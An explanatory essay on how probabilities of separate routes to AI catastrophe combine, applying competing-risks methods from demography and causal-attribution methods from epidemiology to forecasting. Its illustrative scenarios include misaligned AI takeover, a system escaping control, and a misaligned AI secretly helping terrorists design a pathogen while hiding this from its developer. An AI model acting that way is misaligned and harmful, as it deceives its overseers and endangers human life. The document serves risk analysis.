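# Competing Risks and Protective Interactions Between Routes to AI Catastrophe

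## Why the total risk can be smaller than the sum of its parts

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually divide it into routes, which are classes of ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Adding up the probabilities of the routes, as people often do, can overstate the total risk. One catastrophe may leave nothing for another to destroy, several routes may depend on the same conditions, and a smaller disaster may lead governments to adopt measures that make a later catastrophe less likely. The sum can also understate the total, because some routes make others more likely. The error depends largely on what each probability measures.

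### The main routes

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended gain lasting control over humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the broader term "loss of control" for situations where nobody controls an AI system and nobody has a clear way to regain control.

In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack, and the system may work exactly as its developers designed it. According to the same report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

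In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take lasting control of a country or the world. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries about AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government turned them on its political opponents. AI-enabled war is another route, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how military automation could leave less time for checking a warning and for political judgment. It also describes gradual disempowerment, a slower route in which institutions hand so many decisions to AI that people permanently lose their influence without any single disaster.

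These routes can overlap. Barak says the scenarios he lists are not mutually exclusive, and guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI ends badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of several causes, none of them decisive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, but notes that many of them combine several causal pathways and that misuse can enable misalignment. For instance, if a person deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent, the resulting risk belongs in both categories.

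### What the sum can and cannot tell

Adding up the risks from separate routes goes with a disjunctive model of risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, describes a disjunctive model as one in which any of several conditions is enough for disaster, and a conjunctive model as one that requires all of its conditions together. Its conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition model of power-seeking AI, and its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's view that many separate failures would each suffice. Both models can apply at once. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that the risk from any one AI project is conjunctive, while the risk across a series of projects is disjunctive. A list of routes is disjunctive because any one of them is enough for catastrophe, so the total risk is at least as large as the risk from the largest single route, but it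 need not equal the sum.

The upper limit comes from a rule of probability theory called Boole's inequality. For any events A, B and C,

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

A possible future in which both A and B occur counts once in the total risk but twice in the sum of the separate risks. The total therefore cannot exceed the sum, whether or not the routes are independent and however harmfully they interact. This holds only if both calculations use the same events with the same probabilities, so anyone who finds a total above the sum has used different probabilities in the two calculations.

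Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned takeover has a probability of 10%, misuse 6% and seizure of power 4%. The total risk equals their sum, 20%, only if no two of them can occur in the same future. If the routes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.812, so the total is 18.8%. If misuse and seizure of power occur only in futures that also contain a takeover, the total is 10%. The total can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how much the routes overlap.

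When the route probabilities are this small, assuming independence instead of adding them lowers the total by little more than one percentage point, which is well within the error of any such estimate. The difference is much larger for pessimistic estimates. Probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% add up to an impossible 120%, but the total risk is 79% if the routes are independent and 50% if they overlap completely.

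Estimates of total risk often don't specify which kind of probability they add up. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* attributes roughly ten percentage points of that total to unaligned AI, whereas *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) reports the same figure as a one-in-ten risk from unaligned AI. The share of the total and the standalone risk are equal if the one-in-ten is the chance that AI actually causes the catastrophe (a crude probability, in demography), but they differ if it is the chance that AI would cause one if every other danger were absent (a net probability).

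### Preemption, shared causes and forestalling

Preemption means that an existential catastrophe by one route leaves nothing for a later route to destroy. In one possible future, an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2035, but a misaligned AI would otherwise have taken over in 2042. Both stand-alone estimates count that future, even though it contains only one catastrophe. In the independent example above, such futures account for the whole gap between 20% and 18.8%.

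The correction applies only to stand-alone estimates. If each figure is already the probability that its route causes catastrophe first, the events are mutually exclusive, their sum is correct, and subtracting for preemption would count it twice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses in separate domains can be added whether or not the domains are independent, as long as no loss is counted twice. Existential catastrophes easily violate this condition because humanity can be lost only once.

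Shared causes increase the double counting. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. With a race, the probability of takeover is 40%, of misuse 24% and of seizure of power 16%. Without one, the probabilities are 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. Averaged over the two cases, the routes still have probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%. But the danger is concentrated in the futures with a race, where the routes overlap more. The total risk is about 62% with a race and 5% without, or 16.3% overall. The same reasoning weakens the argument from a long series of AI projects. If aligning an AI system with its developers' intentions is hard for one project, it is likely to be hard for all of them, so the tenth project adds less to the total than an independent danger would.

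In forestalling, by contrast, the earlier event is a sub-existential disaster, which does great harm but leaves humanity able to recover and respond in ways that lower the chance of a later catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that covers an internationally enforced halt to dangerous AI development, lists a small-scale disaster among the "warning shots" that might lead to such a halt. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a disaster, and the probability of takeover is 10% if it doesn't happen but 5% if it does, because of the response. The overall probability of takeover is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%. The sum of the three routes falls from 20% to 18.5%, before any allowance for preemption or shared causes.

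A disaster can forestall a later one only if it leaves survivors with the power to act, so forestalling applies to lesser disasters and preemption to final ones. If a forecaster's 10% estimate for takeover already accounts for how the world would react to earlier accidents, lowering it again for forestalling would count the effect twice.

### Why negative correlation does not lower the total

It is tempting to argue that if one route makes another less likely, the two are negatively correlated, and that negative correlation must bring the total down. With fixed route probabilities the opposite is true. For two routes,

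P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The total risk is the sum of the separate risks minus the probability that both occur. Negative correlation lowers that probability, so less is subtracted. With takeover at 10% and misuse at 6%, the total is 10% if misuse occurs only when takeover does, 15.4% if the two are independent, and 16% if they can never occur together.

If the overall probability of each route is held fixed, a lower chance of takeover in some futures must be offset by a higher chance in others. For example, if takeover has an overall probability of 10% but never occurs in the 6% of futures with a misuse catastrophe, its probability in the remaining 94% must be 10/0.94, or about 10.6%. A correlation therefore describes only how a given amount of risk is spread over possible futures. Forestalling reduces that amount, because it lowers the chance of takeover in the futures where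 the misuse catastrophe happens and leaves it unchanged in the others. The overall probability of takeover falls, and so does the total risk.

AI takeover and catastrophic misuse are a plausible candidate for strong negative dependence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. If AGI is misaligned, it may take over. If it is aligned, in the sense that it tries to do what its users want, those users may use it against everyone else. An operator cannot found a dictatorship with an AGI that does not follow instructions, so this sort of misuse seems to require the same alignment that would prevent a takeover. As an invented example, if there is a 50% chance of alignment, a 20% chance of takeover if alignment fails, and a 12% chance of catastrophic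 misuse if it succeeds, then the overall risks are 10% for takeover and 6% for misuse. Because the two cannot both occur, the total risk is 16%, exactly their sum.

The opposition is imperfect in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it as a tradeoff that varies with context, and hold that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse. It also doesn't cover a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen from a much weaker system, years before anyone builds AGI. Still, it is a useful warning, because misalignment and misuse would trade off against each other here without making the total risk any smaller.

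### Routes that raise one another's risk

The discussion so far has concerned totals at or below the sum, but much of the literature on AI risk stresses interactions that make matters worse. An early example is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which divides the subject into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and then discusses how the four connect. In one scenario, a commercial race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. In another, a race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake advances in general capability for advances in safety. Development speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the models, and the company releases a system that escapes control. The paper adds that an arms race in AI weapons would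 make any loss of control deadlier, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. It concludes that the sources of risk might "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another".

These sequences are imagined, so they show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it would operate. Two of the four categories, AI races and careless organisations, are also closer to what Ord calls existential risk factors than to separate routes to catastrophe. A risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. Adding a probability for "AI race" to a probability for "rogue AIs" would therefore count a takeover caused by a race twice. The causal links that Hendrycks and colleagues describe can thus make the world more dangerous while also causing a simple sum of the categories' probabilities to overstate the total risk.

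Harmful interactions can still raise the total above the sum of the stand-alone risks. For example, a lesser disaster, again with a 30% chance, might multiply the chance of a later takeover by some factor, while misuse stays at 6%, seizure of power stays at 4%, and the routes are otherwise independent.

| Effect of the disaster on the chance of takeover | Takeover, overall | Sum of the three routes | Total |
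|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 8.5% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10% | 20% | 18.8% |
| Doubles it | 13% | 23% | 21.5% |

In the last row, the total risk is 21.5%, which exceeds the 20% obtained by assessing each route in isolation and adding the results. Boole's inequality still holds, because the probabilities sum to 23% once the disaster's effect is included. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki write that some interactions reinforce disruption while others let institutions absorb or contain it, and that assessors must therefore estimate each loss within the interacting system instead of carrying it over from an isolated scenario.

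It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether a given disaster protects or harms, because the same event can do either. Barak sketches a future in which a terrorist group uses AI for an attack that is serious but well short of catastrophic. The United States government responds by withholding new models from general release. Advocates of a halt might welcome this restriction, and it removes some opportunities for misuse, but it also opens a path to war. Frontier models remain in use inside the laboratories and for national security, China begins a secret programme of its own, and each side acts out of fear of the other. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

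*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the same doubt more abstractly, using a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI. It predicts that a warning shot will have little effect unless it changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, and that it will speed up the race if the racers hold certain beliefs about themselves and their rivals. In this model, a disaster helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause. The model's players are idealised, so the responses of developers and governments to the incidents of 2026 are better evidence. Still, the model shows that anyone who claims an early disaster would forestall a later one has to establish that the response to the first would reach the developers and systems that would otherwise cause the second.

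## Deciding which probability to state for each route

Demographers use the term "competing risks" for possible events where the first to happen rules out the others. Causes of death are an example, because a person can die only once. Demographers' methods for handling these risks give exact definitions of crude and net probabilities, which people often confuse when estimating AI risk.

### From smallpox to cancer

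In April 1760 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris heard a memoir by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli on deaths from smallpox. Bernoulli favoured inoculation, which meant giving healthy people a mild infection to protect them for life, and he argued for it by calculating how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox. His tables, included in a modern reprint of the memoir, *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004), follow 1,300 newborn children, using the astronomer Edmund Halley's figures for survival at each age. Bernoulli assumed that each year one in eight of those who had never had smallpox would catch it, and that one in eight of those who caught it would die.

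Some of the children killed by smallpox would soon have died of something else, so Bernoulli could not simply count every victim as a survivor. On his assumptions, smallpox killed 17 children in the first year, so without it 1,017 children would reach the age of one instead of 1,000. In the second year, other diseases killed 133 of the 1,000. Bernoulli applied the same death rate to the larger group, which gave 135.3 deaths and left about 882 children alive, and he repeated the step for every later year. By the age of 24, smallpox had killed 98.3 of the original 1,300, but a world without smallpox would have only 79.7 more survivors at that age. The other 18.6 would have died of another disease. Without smallpox, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. Inoculation sometimes killed, so Bernoulli also calculated life expectancy if it killed one child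 in 200, and it was still 29 years 7 months.

The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the memoir that November. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, consider many of his criticisms unreasonable, but they credit him with a method that works for any cause of death, whereas Bernoulli's equations work only for infections that leave survivors immune. D'Alembert's method needs only the number of people alive at each age and the number who die of the cause being studied. Both men assumed that a person's risk of dying from the disease was independent of their risk of dying from anything else.

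Statisticians now apply the same idea in cause-removed life tables, which show how long people would live if a given cause of death disappeared. In the official American tables for 1979–81, *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death* (Curtin and Armstrong, 1988), a white man's lifetime chance of dying of cancer is 21.0%. Removing cancer deaths adds 2.86 years, or 4%, to his life expectancy at birth of 70.82 years. In the tables for 1999–2001, *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), the chance is 22% for the population as a whole, and removing cancer deaths adds a little over three years.

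Many people find these gains surprisingly small. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), in *What difference would it make if cancer were eradicated?*, explained why they are small by tracing the effects of a sudden cure. At first, deaths in the United States would fall by nearly 18%, cancer's share of the total. But the people saved would grow older and face high rates of heart disease, and deaths from other causes would rise. In the long run, at 1964 death rates, American men would live 2.265 years longer, a gain of 3%.

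Keyfitz called the puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. One argument says that curing cancer would prevent 18% of deaths, and another that it would prevent none, because everyone dies of something. Keyfitz answered that the benefit depends on how long the people saved live before another cause kills them. Ending tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably because its victims were often young, whereas cancer strikes only about ten years earlier than heart disease.

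Curing cancer would lengthen life only slightly because human death rates climb steeply with age, so people spared one cause of death usually die of another soon after. If the death rate were the same at every age, removing a cause of 18% of deaths would lengthen life by 22%, not 3%. The small gain from curing cancer therefore doesn't show that closing one route among several always gains little.

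A recent international comparison also suggests that the benefit of removing one danger depends on the dangers that remain. *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of dying of cancer between the ages of 30 and 69 at 6.64% in the most developed countries and 5.93% in the least developed. Yet preventing those deaths would add 1.44 years to life expectancy in the first group and only 0.76 in the second, probably because people in poorer countries are more likely to die of other causes, both before age 30 and after a cancer death is averted.

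### Hazards and the probabilities built from them

The same quantities can describe existential catastrophe. Let T be the time of the first existential catastrophe and D the route that causes it. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Each route contributes its own part, the cause-specific hazard, which for route k is

λₖ(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt and D = k | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0.

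The hazards of all the routes add up to the total hazard. With two routes, the probability of getting through to time t without any existential catastrophe is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ₁(u) + λ₂(u)] du).

For route k to cause the catastrophe at some moment u, humanity must first have survived every route until u. Multiplying the chance of survival by the route's hazard, and adding up over all moments until t, gives the cumulative incidence:

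Cₖ(t) = P(T ≤ t and D = k) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λₖ(u) du.

This is the crude probability, the chance that route k is the first to cause the catastrophe while all the other routes are also open. *Cancer outcomes research*, an article on measuring the burden of cancer, treats "crude probability" and "cumulative incidence" as two names for the same thing. Crude probabilities add up exactly to the total risk:

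C₁(t) + C₂(t) = 1 − S(t).

This holds whether or not the routes are independent.

The net probability is the chance that the route would cause a catastrophe by time t if every other route were closed. If the routes are independent, closing one leaves the hazard of the other as it was, and

Nₖ(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λₖ(u) du).

A route's net probability is the probability that it would end the world if no other route could. Removing the other routes lets more futures survive long enough to be exposed to this one, so its net probability is at least as large as its crude probability. For two independent routes, the sum of the net probabilities exceeds the total risk by N₁N₂, because it counts twice the futures in which both routes would have ended the world on their own.

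Unlike the crude probability, which describes the world as it is, the net probability describes an imaginary world, and its value can depend on the details of that world. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy prevented those deaths, other causes of death would be unaffected, but if people had stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease and chronic lung disease would fall too. The net probability of dying of heart disease would therefore differ between the two worlds.

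Closing the misuse route poses the same difficulty. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist from making a pathogen without reducing the risk of takeover, whereas halting the development of more capable models would reduce both risks. The net probability of takeover "without misuse" is therefore undefined until someone specifies how misuse was prevented. The formula for Nₖ fits DNA screening better than a halt, but even for screening it assumes independence between the routes, and records of which catastrophe came first could never confirm that assumption.

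Keyfitz thought causes of death were usually positively dependent, because people saved from cancer would be more susceptible than average to other diseases. He therefore treated his estimates of the gain from a cure as upper limits. If the conditions that make misuse likely also make takeover likely, a calculation that assumes independence will likewise overstate how much preventing misuse lowers the total probability of catastrophe.

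### Takeover and misuse over twenty years

Suppose the hazard of misaligned takeover is a constant 2% a year, the hazard of catastrophic misuse is a constant 1% a year, and the two are independent. These are invented figures, and real hazards would hardly stay constant while AI systems change as fast as they do, but constant hazards keep the arithmetic simple. (A hazard of 2% a year is a rate. Acting alone for one year, it gives a probability of 1.98%, because the danger in each moment applies only to futures that have survived until then.)

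The combined hazard of 3% a year gives a total risk over 20 years of 1 − exp(−0.03 × 20), or 45.1%. When hazards are constant, each route's share of the total risk equals its share of the combined hazard, so takeover accounts for two thirds and misuse for one third. The net probabilities are 1 − exp(−0.02 × 20) for takeover and 1 − exp(−0.01 × 20) for misuse.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
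| Hazard per year | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Crude probability over 20 years | 30.1% | 15.0% | 45.1% |
| Net probability over 20 years | 33.0% | 18.1% | 51.1% |

The crude probabilities add up to the total. The net probabilities exceed it by 6.0 percentage points, which is 33.0% × 18.1%.

Suppose that somebody closes the misuse route completely and leaves the hazard of takeover unchanged. The total probability of catastrophe falls from 45.1% to 33.0%, or by 12.15 points before rounding. Misuse would have caused the catastrophe in 15.0% of futures, but in 2.9% of futures humanity escapes the misuse catastrophe and then loses control to a misaligned AI before the 20 years are up. These futures correspond to Bernoulli's 18.6 children who escaped smallpox and died of something else.

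Closing the misuse route also raises the crude probability of takeover from 30.1% to 33.0%, even though AI systems are no more dangerous than before. Koller and colleagues find the same pattern in a hypothetical clinical trial. A treatment halves the hazard of the disease under study and leaves the hazard of death from other causes unchanged, but more of the treated patients die of those other causes because more of them live long enough to. Someone tracking only the crude probability of takeover might conclude that the work on misuse had backfired.

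A low crude probability can mislead in the opposite direction. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) analysed records of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants. An analysis that ignored deaths from other causes suggested that patients over 30 were slightly more likely to be cured, meaning they would never relapse. When Putter and Andersen counted those deaths as competing events, they found that the older patients tended instead to die in remission. Similarly, a forecaster may give misuse a low crude probability only because he expects takeover to come first.

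The reductions from closing each route alone also don't sum to the reduction from closing both. Closing takeover alone lowers the total by 27.0 points and closing misuse alone lowers it by 12.15, a sum of 39.1, but closing both removes all 45.1. Curtin and Armstrong note the same pattern in their life tables, where eliminating all accidents adds more to life expectancy than the sum of the gains from eliminating motor vehicle accidents alone and all other accidents alone.

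How much any of this matters depends on the period that the estimate covers.

| Period | Total | Crude, misuse | Sum of net probabilities | Fall in total if misuse is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.96% | 0.99% | 2.98% | 0.98 points |
| 20 years | 45.1% | 15.0% | 51.1% | 12.15 points |
| 100 years | 95.0% | 31.7% | 149.7% | 8.55 points |

Over a single year, the crude and net probabilities are nearly the same because a second catastrophe has little time to follow the first. Over a century, the net probabilities add up to far more than 100%, and closing misuse, which causes almost a third of catastrophes, lowers the total probability of catastrophe by less than nine percentage points. If the hazards lasted forever, closing misuse would not change the total, since takeover would eventually happen anyway, but it would raise the expected wait from 33 years to 50. This is the Taeuber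 paradox again. The gain in time is larger than Keyfitz found for cancer because the hazard of takeover in this example does not rise over time.

### Wording the question

A typical survey question might read: "What is the probability that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2046?" One respondent will take "cause" literally, exclude futures in which misuse causes a catastrophe first, and answer 30.1% in the example above. Another will consider takeover alone and answer 33.0%. A third may estimate how much safer the world would be without the danger of takeover, and answer 27.0%. All three agree about the hazards but interpret the question differently. For misuse, the corresponding answers are 15.0%, 18.1% and 12.15%, so the highest is about one and a half times the lowest.

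At lower levels of risk, it matters little whether a stated probability is crude or net. If Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI is a crude probability, and the risks are independent and keep the same proportions throughout the century, the net probability is 10.4%. Nobody's judgement about AI is precise enough for a difference of 0.4 points to matter. But for a forecaster who thinks catastrophe is about as likely as not, the choice between crude and net can shift the sum of the routes' probabilities by several points.

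Respondents probably won't work out for themselves which probability to state, since medical researchers often fail to do so even with real data. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, all of groups in which competing risks were likely, and found problems with how 35 of them handled those risks. In 24 of the 35, the researchers used a standard method that treats patients who die of another cause as if they had dropped out of the study. This method estimates a net probability, and does so correctly only if the causes are independent. Readers who take the result for a patient's actual risk will overestimate that risk.

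A survey can avoid most of the confusion by asking for one quantity at a time. The following wordings would work for takeover, and a matching set would work for misuse.

| Quantity | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | "What is the probability that an existential catastrophe of any kind will happen before the end of 2046?" | 45.1% |
| Crude probability | "What is the probability that a misaligned takeover will be the first existential catastrophe, and will happen before the end of 2046? If another kind of existential catastrophe happens first, count that future as a no." | 30.1% |
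| Net probability | "Imagine that something made every other kind of existential catastrophe impossible from today, without changing how people develop or use AI in other respects. What is the probability that a misaligned takeover would happen before the end of 2046?" | 33.0% |
| Hazard | "Suppose 2036 begins and no existential catastrophe has happened. What is the probability that a misaligned takeover will happen during that year, before any other existential catastrophe?" | About 2% |

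For the net question, respondents must imagine that something has made the other catastrophes impossible. The shorter question "What is the probability of a takeover, given that no misuse catastrophe happens?" has a different answer. Read as an ordinary conditional probability, it excludes the 15.0% of futures in which misuse happens first. Takeover happens in 30.1 of the remaining 85.0 percentage points, which is 35.4%. The net probability also counts the takeovers that would have happened in the excluded futures without the misuse. Takeover would have followed within the 20 years in 2.9 of those 15.0 points, a lower rate than elsewhere because part of the period had already passed. Adding 2.9 to 30.1 gives 33.0%.

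To answer the net question, respondents must also picture a strange world in which AI is as capable and widely available as they expect but nobody can use it to cause a catastrophe. Some will be unable to separate AI's capability and availability from the possibility of such misuse. The crude question is about the world respondents expect, and its answers can be added up, so it is the better choice for a published list of routes that is supposed to sum to a total.

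However, a crude probability for one route depends on the respondent's opinion of all the others. Curtin and Armstrong warn that two groups can have identical death rates from one disease but different chances of eventually dying of it, because other causes kill them at different rates. Similarly, suppose two biosecurity specialists both put the hazard of catastrophic misuse at 1% a year, but one puts the hazard of takeover at 2% and the other at 10%. Over 20 years, the first should report a crude probability of 15.0% for misuse and the second 8.1%. A reader would wrongly infer that they disagree widely about the hazard of misuse, when they disagree only about takeover.

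Stating hazards avoids this difficulty. Koller and colleagues recommend cause-specific hazards for studying what produces a disease, and cumulative incidence for telling patients what is likely to happen to them. A specialist in one route can likewise estimate its hazard for each year, assuming the world has survived until then, without predicting which catastrophe will come first. The formulas above then turn a full set of hazards into crude probabilities and a total.

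## Assigning a jointly caused catastrophe to a route

Crude probabilities add up to the total risk only if each catastrophe belongs to exactly one route, and some catastrophes would belong to two. Suppose a terrorist group wants to kill as many people as possible with a pathogen but can't design one. A misaligned AI system can, and people stand in the way of its goal, but it has no laboratory. Neither could carry out the attack alone, but the system gives the group a design and hides this from its developer. The group grows and releases the pathogen, almost everyone dies, and nobody is left who could take control back from the system.

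This case is both misuse, because people deliberately used AI to cause harm, and a misaligned takeover, because an AI system pursuing a goal nobody intended gained lasting control. If specialists in both routes count it, the total includes it twice, and if each group leaves it to the other, the total omits it. Omission is easy when an analysis contrasts the two routes. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weigh the risk from misaligned AGI against the risk from misuse of aligned AGI, and neither category covers misuse of a misaligned system.

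### The first event and the last

Statisticians make a similar choice when a death has several causes. French death certificates for 2010 listed an average of 3.4 causes each, according to *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2016), but official statistics generally attribute each death to only one. An international conference agreed in 1948 that this should be the underlying cause, which the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death* defines as the illness or injury that started the sequence leading to death, or the circumstances of a fatal accident or act of violence. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* explains that this choice serves prevention, because public health measures save lives by breaking the chain of events.

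The route assigned to the terrorist attack depends on where the causal chain starts. The attack counts as misuse if the group decided on it and then looked for an AI system to help, and as a takeover if the system picked out the group and approached it. One could also trace the chain further back, to the training run that gave the system its goal before the group existed. Death statistics have detailed conventions for such cases, but under CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), a more suitable cause sometimes supersedes the originating one. A forecaster using a first-event rule would need conventions too, for instance that the chain starts with the first act aimed at the attack.

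The choice of rule can change the statistics considerably. Piffaretti and colleagues recalculated French death rates, giving the underlying cause half the weight and dividing the other half among contributing conditions outside the main chain of events. The death rate rose by 30% for diabetes and 34% for mental disorders, and fell by 7% for cancers and other tumours. When every cause on a death certificate received equal weight, the rate for tumours fell by 36%, although the total number of deaths was the same under each method. A convention for joint catastrophes could likewise shift several percentage points between takeover and misuse even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

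Advertisers often credit the final event instead. If a customer sees a display advertisement, then later clicks on a search advertisement and buys the product, the "last-click" rule gives the search advertisement all the credit. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, object that this neglects the display advertisement, which may have made the customer more responsive to the search advertisement. In the terrorist attack, the final event is a person releasing the pathogen, so the catastrophe counts as misuse whoever began the plot. The rule is easy to apply, but it would classify as misuse every takeover in which the AI system recruits malicious people for the last step.

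Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain why people mistake the final event for the only cause. Someone who turns on a light thinks of the switch as the cause because the power supply, wiring and bulb the light also needs were already in place. A misaligned system that had been running unnoticed for a year before a catastrophe would be easy to overlook as a cause for the same reason.

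### Causes that need one another

The light switch illustrates a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome, and each member of the set is a component cause. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and the same component can appear in more than one.

For AI, one sufficient cause might consist of a misaligned system, a willing terrorist group, a laboratory and poor screening of DNA orders. A second might combine the misaligned system with robots that can do laboratory work, so that it needs no human accomplices. A third might combine the terrorist group with an obedient system that lacks safeguards. The misaligned system is part of the first two causes, and the terrorist group is part of the first and third. An attack that results from the first cause requires both,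 so it can't be attributed to only one of them.

Lawyers test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a given act. The attack needed both the misaligned system and the group to succeed, so both pass the test. Each is therefore responsible for 100% of the catastrophe, and the shares add up to 200%.

The same thing happens with disease rates. In a hypothetical example by Rothman and Greenland, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 12 among those who both smoke and drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 1 among those who do neither. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without drinking, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares total 142% because some cases needed both causes and count towards each.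 Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares "has no upper limit".

They also describe a mistake that this makes possible. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases, leaving much less than 40% for the workplace. But smoking and asbestos at work can both be causes of the same case. If many AI takeovers would need malicious human help, it is the same mistake to argue that preventing misuse could remove at most 20% of existential risk from AI because takeover accounts for 80%.

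The apparent cause can also depend on what an observer takes for granted. Rothman and Greenland cite yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will blame the diet. Similarly, an analyst who assumes there will always be terrorists will see the joint attack as an alignment failure, while one who assumes some AI systems will always be misaligned will see it as a biosecurity failure.

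The but-for test can also assign too little responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. If either bullet alone would have killed the victim, removing one assassin would not have prevented the death, so neither passes the test. The AI equivalent is a catastrophe in which terrorists and a misaligned system attack independently and either attack alone would have been enough.

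### Dividing the total in numbers

Suppose the total risk would be 8% if only takeover were possible, 5% if only misuse were possible, and 11% if both were possible. The 8% and 5% are net probabilities. Closing the takeover route would lower the total from 11% to 5%, so takeover's but-for share is 6 percentage points. Closing the misuse route would lower it to 8%, so misuse's share is 3 points. These shares sum to 9 points, which leaves 2 of the 11 unassigned.

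The Shapley value, a method from game theory, assigns all 11. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide fairly a surplus that several producers created together. It averages what each producer adds to the total across every order in which they could join.

With two routes there are two orders. Starting with both closed, opening takeover first adds 8 points, and opening misuse then adds 3. In the other order, misuse adds 5 and takeover then adds 6. The average for takeover is (8 + 6)/2 = 7 and for misuse (5 + 3)/2 = 4, and these sum to 11. For n routes, with v(S) as the total risk when only the routes in the set S are open, the share of route k is

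φₖ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include k. With four routes, this requires an estimate of the total risk for each of the 15 possible combinations of open routes, and few forecasters could supply them with any confidence.

If the routes make each other more dangerous, the but-for shares can add up to more than the total. Suppose the stand-alone risks are still 8 and 5, but the total with both routes open is 16, because some misaligned systems need human accomplices and some terrorists need a system that will deceive its developer for them. Closing takeover removes 11 points and closing misuse removes 8. These add up to 19 because attacks that need both routes are counted twice.

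| Total with both routes open | But-for shares: takeover, misuse | Sum | Shapley shares: takeover, misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6, 3 | 9 | 7, 4 | 11 |
| 13 | 8, 5 | 13 | 8, 5 | 13 |
| 16 | 11, 8 | 19 | 9.5, 6.5 | 16 |

The routes can interact even when the total is 13, exactly the sum of the stand-alone risks. Pearce and Greenland (2023) show why in *On causal and preventive interdependence*. Two people might be exposed to the same two hazards, where either hazard alone would make the first person ill but the second would fall ill only if exposed to both. Each hazard alone would then cause one illness and both together would cause two, so the effects add up exactly even though the second person's illness has a joint cause. Likewise, futures in which catastrophe needs both routes raise the total above the sum, futures in which either route would suffice lower it, and equal numbers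 of each cancel out.

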